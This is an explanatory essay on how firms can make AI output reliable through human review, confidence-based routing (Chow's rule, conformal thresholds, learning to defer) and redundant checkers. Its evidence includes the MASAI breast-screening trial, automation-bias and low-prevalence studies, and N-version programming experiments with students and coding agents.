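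The company doesn't seem to have suffered from reducing review so far. Developers didn't undo merged changes any more often, and AI-written pull requests weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. Much of the earlier review may have caught little, or the harm may not have appeared yet. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they point out that their measures miss service failures, unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain, so they can't rule out a slow decline.

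The company was unusually keen on AI, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros, a company that sells engineering analytics. In that data, time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. But the review misreports METR's follow-up as leaving the original developers' result essentially unchanged,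 so its summaries need checking.

Some developers have responded by using AI to review code as well. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 percent of survey respondents had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and between 13 and 23 percent had let it write review comments on its own. Such reviews help only if the reviewing AI doesn't repeat the mistakes of the AI that wrote the code.

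Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for the effect of human bottlenecks on finished software. They compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, before and after they adopted AI tools, with similar developers from a year earlier. The most advanced tools, used on top of the earlier ones, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, notes that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. A fairer comparison excludes those agents, and shows a 140 percent rise in commits and a 30 percent rise in releases.

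Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a version of Kremer's O-ring model, in which each stage combines the AI's output with human work such as review. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. If the two counted equally at one stage, tripling the AI's output would raise what the stage produces by about 24 percent, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26 percent.

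This number doesn't prove that reviewers are the bottleneck, because the researchers chose it to fit the gap they wanted to explain. Developers may also release less than they write because they have to test products, decide what to build and find users. More new apps have appeared in app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps hasn't risen. Weak demand may be part of the reason, and faster review wouldn't fix that.

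### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may not catch 80 percent of the errors. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problems that arise when engineers automate a plant and keep people to watch over it. The operators have little to do except wait for a rare fault, and people can't concentrate for long on a screen where almost nothing happens. They also lose the skill they need to deal with the fault, because they no longer practise the work. And if the firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operators do, it is hard to see how they could check its decisions.

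Catalini and colleagues describe a long-term version of this problem. Reviewers learn to judge work by doing it when they are junior. If AI does the junior work, the firm saves money now but may have few competent reviewers in ten or twenty years. Catalini and colleagues suggest replacing the lost practice with realistic simulations, much as pilots use flight simulators.

Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine too readily *automation bias*. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed it in a 1999 experiment with a simulated cockpit. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only their instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it were more likely to miss the event than those without it. Many also followed the aid's advice when it was wrong, even though their instruments contradicted it. A reviewer who reads an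 AI's answer before forming their own is in a similar position.

People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, even if nothing else changes. In search experiments, people look through images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment in which the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when targets appeared in 1 percent of images instead of 50 percent. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in 10 percent of images or fewer. Training doesn't remove the problem. The same paper gives miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners, though these come from particular studies and aren't typical.

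Reviewing a document is closer to these experiments than to watching a control panel. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older studies of attention used signals that vanished after a moment, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. People still miss rare targets even when they could have looked for longer. But searching for one known object differs from searching a contract for any kind of mistake, so the size of the effect on people reviewing AI output is uncertain.

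If the effect does carry over, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as the AI improves. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10 to 1 percent, while the share of errors that the reviewer misses rises from 20 to 60 percent. The rate of undetected errors then falls from 2 to 0.6 percent, so a tenfold drop in the AI's errors reduces errors in the final work only about threefold. If the reviewer missed 80 percent of errors, the rate would be 0.8 percent, compared with 1 percent without review, and she would add only about a tenth of a nine.

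Review might still be worth its cost. If each error costs the firm $50,000, a reviewer who catches only a fifth of a 99 percent reliable AI's errors saves about $100 per task and costs $15. The firm would be right to pay for this, but the review wouldn't make the AI safe enough for the job. The final work would be only 99.2 percent reliable, and in the earlier example a job with such losses required roughly 99.9 percent.

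Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the remedy depends on the cause. One explanation is that people who rarely find a target come to expect nothing, so they want stronger evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse past experiments in these terms in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Another explanation is that attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of searches, and they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. Telling reviewers about their mistakes may help with the first problem, while shorter shifts and more varied work may do more for attention.

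Neither problem is easy to fix. One group of researchers tried seven changes to a search task, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only one change helped people find more of the rare targets, which was mixing in short bursts where targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also caused more false alarms.

A firm can copy this by planting known errors in the reviewer's queue, though the evidence that planting improves detection is weak. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted cases in simulated cancer screening and found them no better than having two people read every image. Planted errors are still useful because they are the only practical way to measure d when real errors are rare. By the rule of three, a reviewer who catches 60 planted errors out of 60 probably misses fewer than 5 percent. The planted errors have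 to resemble the AI's real ones, or the firm will learn only how well the reviewer catches planted errors.

### When the person is worse than the AI

Experiments on people and AI making decisions together point to another limit on human review. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It reports the differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

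In experiments, people with AI did better on average than people alone, by an effect size of 0.64, which is the usual argument for keeping a person involved. But the combination did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, by an effect size of 0.23.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks, and its AI was right 73 percent of the time on both of the tasks below.

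| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

When people classified bird images, help from an AI less accurate than they were cut their error rate from 19 to 10 percent. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they overruled the AI often enough to do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

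For a firm, this means that a reviewer has to be better than the AI at whatever she is checking. A senior lawyer can usefully review a memo by an AI that works at a junior lawyer's level. If the AI becomes more accurate than she is, her corrections may do more harm than good, unless she has information that it lacks or checks in some other way, such as calling the client. As the AI improves, its errors become rarer and harder to see, and the reviewer may also lose her advantage in judging them.

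The experiments are a poor guide to the size of the effect in high-stakes work today. They predate current models, many used paid online participants, and most scored average accuracy, so a trivial mistake counted as much as a fatal one. A doctor who slightly lowered an AI's average accuracy but stopped its rare lethal errors would seem to make the results worse. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision, which is only one way to organise the work.

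The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI reduced performance by 0.27 when they had to choose among fixed options, and seemed to raise it by 0.19 when they had to write or create something. The second figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. This may be because people and AI naturally do different parts of creative work, while in the decision experiments both usually made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments divided the task between the AI and the person in advance, as many firms would do anyway. They showed a small gain of 0.22, which is too uncertain to rely on.

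## Letting AI handle clear cases and people the rest

A person who reviews every AI answer spends most of her time on answers that were right. A firm can instead let the AI act alone on the cases it is likely to get right and have a person do the others. If the job requires 99.9 percent reliability, the AI has to meet that standard only on the cases it handles alone. A system that is right 90 percent of the time overall might qualify, as long as nearly all its errors fall among the cases that go to a person.

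Researchers call this selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes such a system as two functions, one that produces an answer and one that decides whether to use it. One number that matters is coverage, the share of cases where the system uses its answer. If every error counts the same, the other is the error rate among those cases.

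### Chow's rule

Suppose the AI has answered a case and has a chance e of being wrong. An error costs L, and escalating the case to a person costs E. Using the answer costs eL on average, so the firm should use it when

eL < E, or e < E / L

If escalation costs $10 and an error costs $1,000, the AI should handle only the cases where its chance of error is below 1 percent. If an error costs $50,000, the limit is 0.02 percent. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who worked out the best way to balance errors against the cost of rejecting a case.

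If the person charges H and errs with probability p, then E is H + pL, and the condition becomes e < p + H / L. This is the break-even rule for unattended AI applied to a single case, but it leaves out the AI's cost because the firm has already paid for the AI's answer.

A firm may need a different limit for each decision the AI can make. A bank might lose $1,000 by approving a fraudulent payment and $50 in goodwill by blocking a genuine one. If escalating a case to a person costs $10, the bank should let the AI approve a payment when the chance of fraud is below 1 percent, and block it when the chance that it is genuine is below 20 percent. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows the cost of escalation to vary from case to case, which makes sense if some cases need a senior specialist.

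The firm only has to know whether the chance of error is above or below the limit, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a 20 percent limit, where it makes no difference whether an answer is 88 or 96 percent likely to be right. This is less helpful at high stakes, because telling a 0.01 percent chance of error from a 0.03 percent chance takes thousands of past cases.

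### Coverage and error rate in 1,000 cases

Suppose an AI does 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The firm sorts the cases from the AI's most confident answer to its least and considers how far down the list to let the AI act alone. Sending a case to a person costs $10, and an error costs $1,000. This example assumes for now that the person makes no mistakes.

| Cases, most confident first | Errors in this group | Coverage if the AI keeps this group and those above | Error rate among kept cases | Total cost |
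|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 400 | 1 | 40% | 0.25% | $7,000 |
| Next 200 | 1 | 60% | 0.33% | $6,000 |
| Next 200 | 8 | 80% | 1.25% | $12,000 |
| Next 100 | 25 | 90% | 3.9% | $36,000 |
| Last 100 | 65 | 100% | 10% | $100,000 |

Having people handle all 1,000 cases would cost $10,000. The cheapest choice is for the AI to handle 60 percent of the cases and people the rest, as Chow's rule predicts, because the AI errs on 0.5 percent of the second group and 4 percent of the third. Two cases then end in an error, compared with 100 if the AI handled them all.

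The firm has to compare the limit with the error rate of the cases it is about to add, not with the error rate of all the cases the AI keeps. Suppose a manager wants fewer than 1 percent of the kept cases to be wrong and adds half of the third group. The AI would then keep 700 cases and get about six wrong, or 0.86 percent. But the extra 100 cases would save $1,000 in escalation and cost $4,000 in errors.

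If an error costs $50,000, people should do all the work, because no group meets the limit of one error in 5,000 cases. Even in the first group, the AI gets one case in 400 wrong. An unreliable system can do part of a high-stakes job only if its most confident answers are almost never wrong.

A risk–coverage curve plots error rate against coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) draws one by moving the confidence threshold from 0 to 1, then summarises it by the area under the curve and the error rates at 80 and 90 percent coverage. The area is a poor guide for high-stakes work because it includes coverage levels that no careful firm would use.

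### Ranking cases correctly

The table depends mainly on discrimination, or how well the AI's confidence ranks the cases. An AI that gives 90 percent confidence on every case and is right 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the firm can do no better than escalate at random. If it escalated 400 cases that way, about 60 errors would remain among the other 600. An AI that overstates its confidence on every case but ranks the cases correctly would produce the same table, and the firm could find the right threshold from past results.

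Calibration matters if the firm applies Chow's rule directly to the AI's stated probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed these probabilities were known, and that later researchers found the rule did poorly when the estimates were badly off. A firm can correct bad calibration with a few hundred labelled cases, but this won't make the probabilities any better at ranking cases. It is therefore discouraging that the Princeton researchers found clear progress in calibration but much less in discrimination, which is this ability to rank.

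A threshold can also stop working when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a program that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer risk from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version gave it to 93.5 percent. This is an improvement, but a clinic that had based its staffing and safety checks on the old scores would have to reset them. The mix of cases can also change, even if the software stays the same.

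The AI's most dangerous errors are those it makes with high confidence. An assistant with an out-of-date price list will be as sure of the wrong price as it was of the right one. The firm will find such errors only if its random checks include cases the AI handles itself.

### Confidence signals for language models

A program that sorts images into categories gives each category a probability. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) recounts how researchers in 2017 used the highest probability as a confidence score for neural networks. A language model that writes a paragraph doesn't produce a single probability that the paragraph is true, so engineers have to estimate its confidence some other way.

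The simplest way to identify clear cases is to ask the model how confident it is. This takes little extra computation, but a model may give nearly the same high number every time. Another method uses the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. These reflect uncertainty about phrasing as well as facts. For example, a model may assign a high probability to a date but split the probability for the word before it between "in" and "during".

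A third method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. Like the voting described earlier, this fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

Engineers can also have a model check the answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested small models checking their own work. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the researchers kept the 80 percent of Qwen-7B's answers with the highest average word probability, and 36.9 percent of those were wrong. When they instead kept the 80 percent that the model's own check rated highest, 27.1 percent were wrong. With errors limited to 10 percent of the kept answers, the check raised the share of answers that could be kept from 0.9 to 46.3 percent.

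The check helped much less on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The error rate at 80 percent coverage fell only from 44.4 to 39.5 percent. Ranking answers by the total probability of their words did better, at 37.5 percent. These models are small, and their error rates are far too high for serious work. But the experiment shows that a signal can work on one kind of question and help little on another, so a firm has to test it on its own cases.

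*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) estimates a model's confidence from its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It combines this estimate with a decision rule that, much like Chow's rule, weighs the value of answering against the value of abstaining.

Developers can also train a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that researchers have often judged such training unfairly, by measuring accuracy on the questions the model answered without counting how many it refused. A fair test compares the trained model with a simple confidence threshold when both answer the same share of questions. The threshold is also more practical because the firm can move it when costs change, while training gives the model one level of caution.

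With any of these signals, the firm still has to choose a threshold. Conformal methods and their relatives do this with a calibration set, a batch of cases with known answers that weren't used to build the system. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) measures the error rate among the accepted answers at each threshold, adds a margin for bad luck, and picks the most permissive threshold whose error rate, including the margin, stays within the target. This guarantees with high probability that the true error rate among accepted answers is within the target, whichever signal the firm uses.

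The margin can be large. If the 1,000 cases in the table were the calibration set, the AI would have made two errors in 600 kept cases, or 0.33 percent, but the firm could claim with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate was below about 1.05 percent. A stricter cutoff wouldn't help, because one error in 400 kept cases gives a higher limit of about 1.2 percent. With three times as many cases and the same error rates, the limit at 60 percent coverage would fall to about 0.66 percent.

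By the rule of three, a firm that wants to show 99.9 percent reliability at 60 percent coverage needs a calibration set of 5,000 cases, with no errors among the 3,000 the AI handles itself. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. It is also an average, so it can hold overall while the system fails badly on one group of customers.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on routing comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

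In the procedure described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had set the scale so that roughly a tenth of scans would get each score. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the scores. On scans that scored 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists looked at after first reading the scan without them. They were to call back nearly all women in the top 1 percent for risk. The program failed to score 0.8 percent of scans, and two radiologists read those as usual.

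The scores separated the scans very well. Lång and colleagues give these figures for the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 5,077 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the reading workload and the cancers found among all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

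| Result | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The researchers designed the trial to show that interval cancers would be at most 20 percent more common with AI. The rate was 12 percent lower, but the margin of error ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore met its target narrowly and didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The Straits Times report *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast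 cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* gives the 12 percent drop without this range.

The extra cancers are also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, so finding them sooner may help. Others might never have caused harm. Lång and colleagues raised this concern about the additional in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, though Hernström and colleagues later found that about half of the additional ones were high-grade.

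MASAI can't show whether the scores, the marks or the different workload helped radiologists find more cancers. Routing may have made radiologists less likely to miss rare targets, because they found cancer in one in 14 of the top-scoring scans, compared with about one in 160 across the whole AI group. The trial also used only one AI system, one make of machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

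A radiologist read every scan, so the AI never handled a case alone. If it had cleared the women with scores from 1 to 7, by a rough estimate it would have handled 76 percent of all the women screened and missed six of the 244 cancers found. That is an error rate of about 0.02 percent among the women cleared, or 3.7 nines. The rate is low partly because cancer is so rare. A program that cleared every woman would be right about 99.4 percent of the time.

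Chow's rule gives a more useful comparison, between the cost of having a radiologist read the scans and the value of the cancers found. If a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, finding each of those six cancers took about 100 hours. At $200 an hour, that is about $20,000 per cancer. A health service that values finding a cancer early at more than that should keep having radiologists read these scans, even though the AI is right on about 99.98 percent of them.

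Norwegian researchers estimated the effect of leaving low-risk scans to AI by applying a program to 30,724 past examinations. According to the editorial *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), this would have cut radiologists' reading by about 70 percent and missed 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening found. No trial has tested this with scans that only AI reads, and Gommers told reporters that MASAI doesn't support replacing health professionals with AI.

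### Faster sorting, same wait

In the LungIMPACT trial, AI flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could read them first. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested whether this would get patients to a CT scan and a diagnosis sooner. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays at five British National Health Service trusts, and the AI did not speed up diagnosis, according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*.

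AI cut the typical time for an X-ray report from 47 hours to 34, according to *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, a statement from University Hospitals Birmingham. But the typical wait from X-ray to CT scan was 53 days with or without AI. Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, diagnosis took 44 days with AI and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The hospitals hadn't changed any of the steps after the X-ray report, and the 13 hours saved are only about 1 percent of a 53-day wait.

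Earlier results had looked better. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported interim figures in which patients with AI prioritisation waited 27 days for a CT scan instead of 32. But the researchers ultimately advised against using AI to reorder the reading list in this setting.

Routing can also shift work rather than reduce it. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled studies of several ways to use AI. Sorting scans by risk consistently halved radiologists' reading, but replacing the second reader with AI could shift work to the meetings that settle disagreements. Even halving the reading may free less time than expected, because a radiologist reads a screening mammogram in 30 to 60 seconds. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that halving this work would have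 only a low to moderate effect on total workload at Norwegian breast centres.

### The people who get the other cases

Cases vary more in most jobs than in mammogram reading, and the AI will usually keep the quick ones. Suppose that in the example of 1,000 cases, the 600 easy ones take a person two minutes each and the other 400 take ten. If the AI escalates only the hard cases, she has 60 percent fewer cases but works only 23 percent fewer hours. Her day also gets more tiring, and her error rate will probably be higher than her old average, which included easy cases, so a firm should not use that average as p in Chow's rule.

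The choice of cases can also distort a reviewer's judgement. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) gives the example of an airport screener who receives only the bags that a program couldn't clear. If these nearly always contain pointed but harmless objects, she may learn to dismiss pointed objects quickly. The paper hypothesises that lopsided sets of escalated cases reduce people's attention and clash with the mix they expect. Adding some ordinary cases to her queue would be an easy precaution.

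Doctors may also lose skills as they come to rely on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit. But in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI. When these doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before the centres introduced AI. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something other than AI may explain the drop. The AI pointed out growths but didn't take cases away. Doctors who stopped seeing routine cases altogether would get even less practice than these doctors did.

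A firm must also decide how many people to keep. If a team averages ten escalated cases an hour and they arrive independently, it will get more than 12 in about one hour out of five. A team that averages 100 will get more than 120 in about one hour out of 45. Small firms therefore need proportionally more spare staff than large ones, or have to let customers wait.

The worst peaks come when many cases become difficult at once. If a supplier changes its invoice format and the AI's coverage falls from 80 to 50 percent, the number of escalated cases rises within a day to two and a half times its usual level. Under Chow's rule, a manager should relax the threshold to clear the queue only as far as the delay makes escalation more expensive. If the cost of escalating a case rises from $10 to $30, the AI can handle cases with up to a 3 percent chance of error instead of 1 percent, but it is probably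 also less reliable than usual on the cases that caused the queue.

### Learning to defer

A router that uses only the AI's confidence can send people cases that they get wrong more often than the AI does. In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose the person gets 5 percent of the third group wrong. Escalating one of these cases then costs $10 plus an expected loss of $50, which raises the limit on the AI's error rate to 6 percent. The AI gets only 4 percent of the group wrong, so it should keep those cases after all.

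*Learning to defer* trains a model to answer some cases and pass the rest to a person, taking the person's errors into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model on past cases that include both the expert's decisions and the right answers. The training penalty counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases it passes on. This penalty is hard to minimise directly because each decision is simply right or wrong, so Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother one that leads to the same best system given enough data.

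Suppose a firm handles 1,000 claims for water damage and 1,000 for theft, and its staff have time for half of them.

| Claim | AI's error rate | Person's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Water damage | 4% | 6% |
| Theft | 3% | 0.5% |

A router that uses only the AI's confidence would send people the water-damage claims, because the AI is less reliable on them. The AI would make 30 errors and the people 60. A system that had learned to defer would send people the theft claims instead, which would halve the total to 45 errors. Such a system can give the AI the cases on which it is less reliable, if people are even less reliable on them.

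The data is hard to get. By the rule of three, to show that one person errs on less than 0.5 percent of theft claims, the firm must see that person judge 600 of them without a mistake. It needs this for each kind of claim and perhaps for each employee. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) proposes choosing which cases to show the expert so that the model learns where she goes wrong from as few examples as possible.

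Many researchers use simulated experts instead of real ones. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for fraud detection, simulates reviewers whose chance of error depends on the case and on the score the AI gave it. This is more realistic than assuming that a reviewer errs equally often on every case, but a firm can't be sure that its own staff behave like the simulated reviewers.

People's performance also changes. A reviewer may improve with practice, tire during a shift, or get worse at a kind of case the system has stopped sending her. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem. A firm that assesses its staff's strengths only once may go on sending people cases they no longer handle well, so it has to keep testing them along with the AI.

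## Checking whether AI errors coincide

A firm that passes an AI's hard cases to people, or has a second AI check the first, relies on the AI and its backup making different mistakes. An error rate doesn't show whether they do, or whether one system's errors come all at once. Suppose two systems each get one payment in 1,000 wrong, and a firm makes a million payments a year. One system makes about three errors a day, and a clerk can follow up on each one. The other makes all 1,000 errors in one afternoon after a software update, which could bankrupt the firm.

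### Where people and AI go wrong

People's mistakes are fairly easy to anticipate. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) notes that people usually err at the edge of what they know, so someone who makes one calculus mistake tends to make others. People also err more when tired or distracted, and someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it. Organisations have built safeguards around these patterns. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they repeat a task for too long. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' mistakes, by contrast, seem random. A model may be as likely to get a very easy question wrong as a hard one, and its answers sound equally confident either way.

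If AI errors are spread evenly across easy and hard cases, the common safeguard of rechecking only the hard cases will miss most of them. Suppose 100 of a firm's 1,000 cases are hard, and an experienced clerk gets ten cases wrong, nine of them hard ones. A colleague who rechecks the hard cases can find nine of the ten errors. If an AI also makes ten errors, but they are spread evenly across all 1,000 cases, the same recheck can find only one. To find the rest, the colleague would have to check the other 900 cases.

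The essay has no data of its own, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested whether a model gets groups of questions right or wrong together, as it would if they depended on the same missing knowledge. Across 24 models, it found little grouping beyond what overall skill explains, and the largest pattern was one small model's preference for certain answer letters. This fits the claim that AI errors don't cluster by topic. The Princeton researchers' finding that models are often bad at ranking their own answers fits the claim about confidence.

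Evidence from programming points the other way. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. The programs were especially likely to fail together on boundary cases, such as the largest allowed input, which an experienced tester would check first. Schneier and Sanders also list ways models err like people. For instance, the wording of a question can change models' answers, and some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle.

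A firm can find out which pattern its own AI follows by having staff rate the difficulty of a sample of cases before they see the AI's answers, then counting the AI's errors at each difficulty level. If most of the errors are in the hard cases, checking the hard cases will work as well for the AI as it does for people.

### What correlation does to a second check

Suppose two checkers each miss 1 percent of the errors they look for. If they miss errors independently, 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent, get past both checkers. But if the second misses 30 percent of the errors that the first missed, 0.3 percent get past both, which is 30 times as many.

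| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Errors that both miss | Nines the second checker adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 2 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.2 |
| 100% | 1% | 0 |

In every row the second checker misses 1 percent of all errors, so a firm can't tell which row it is in by testing each checker separately.

Researchers usually report the overlap as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If both checkers miss a share p of errors, the second misses this share of the errors that the first missed:

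p + ρ(1 − p)

When p is small, this is close to ρ, so a correlation of 0.3 means that the second checker repeats about 30 percent of the first one's misses. The problem remains as checkers improve. If both missed a tenth as many errors and the correlation stayed at about 0.3, the share of errors that both miss would fall tenfold, to 0.03 percent, whereas with independent checkers it would fall a hundredfold.

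### The N-version experiment

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

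Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to the same specification, which was to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07 percent of inputs, slightly better than 99.9 percent reliability. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if their failures had been independent. They actually did so 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. One program failed 323 times, and a program from the other university failed on all of those inputs.

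About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. To test whether three points lie on a line, for example, some students measured the angle the points form and forgot that it can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. The students who answered a questionnaire named similar parts as the most difficult.

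Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion because they had studied only one small program, written by programmers who mostly had little work experience. They thought N-version programming could still help, though less than the theory predicted. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

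Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and asked each agent to write the program in three languages. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two of the 15 launch conditions. Both conditions involve the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through the points, which can be larger.

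Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs. The vote never failed in 68 percent of the groups, compared with 56 percent of single programs. But the groups that did fail got about 416 inputs wrong on average, roughly as many as a typical faulty program did alone. In almost a third of the groups, voting did little except remove the very worst results.

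Nogueira and colleagues found a similar shortfall on a wider range of problems. A vote among five programs raised the success rate from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Five programs from the same model achieved 24 percent of the possible gain. Most of the models were small or at least a year old, and the researchers left out very easy and very hard problems, so the percentages may differ for current models on everyday work.

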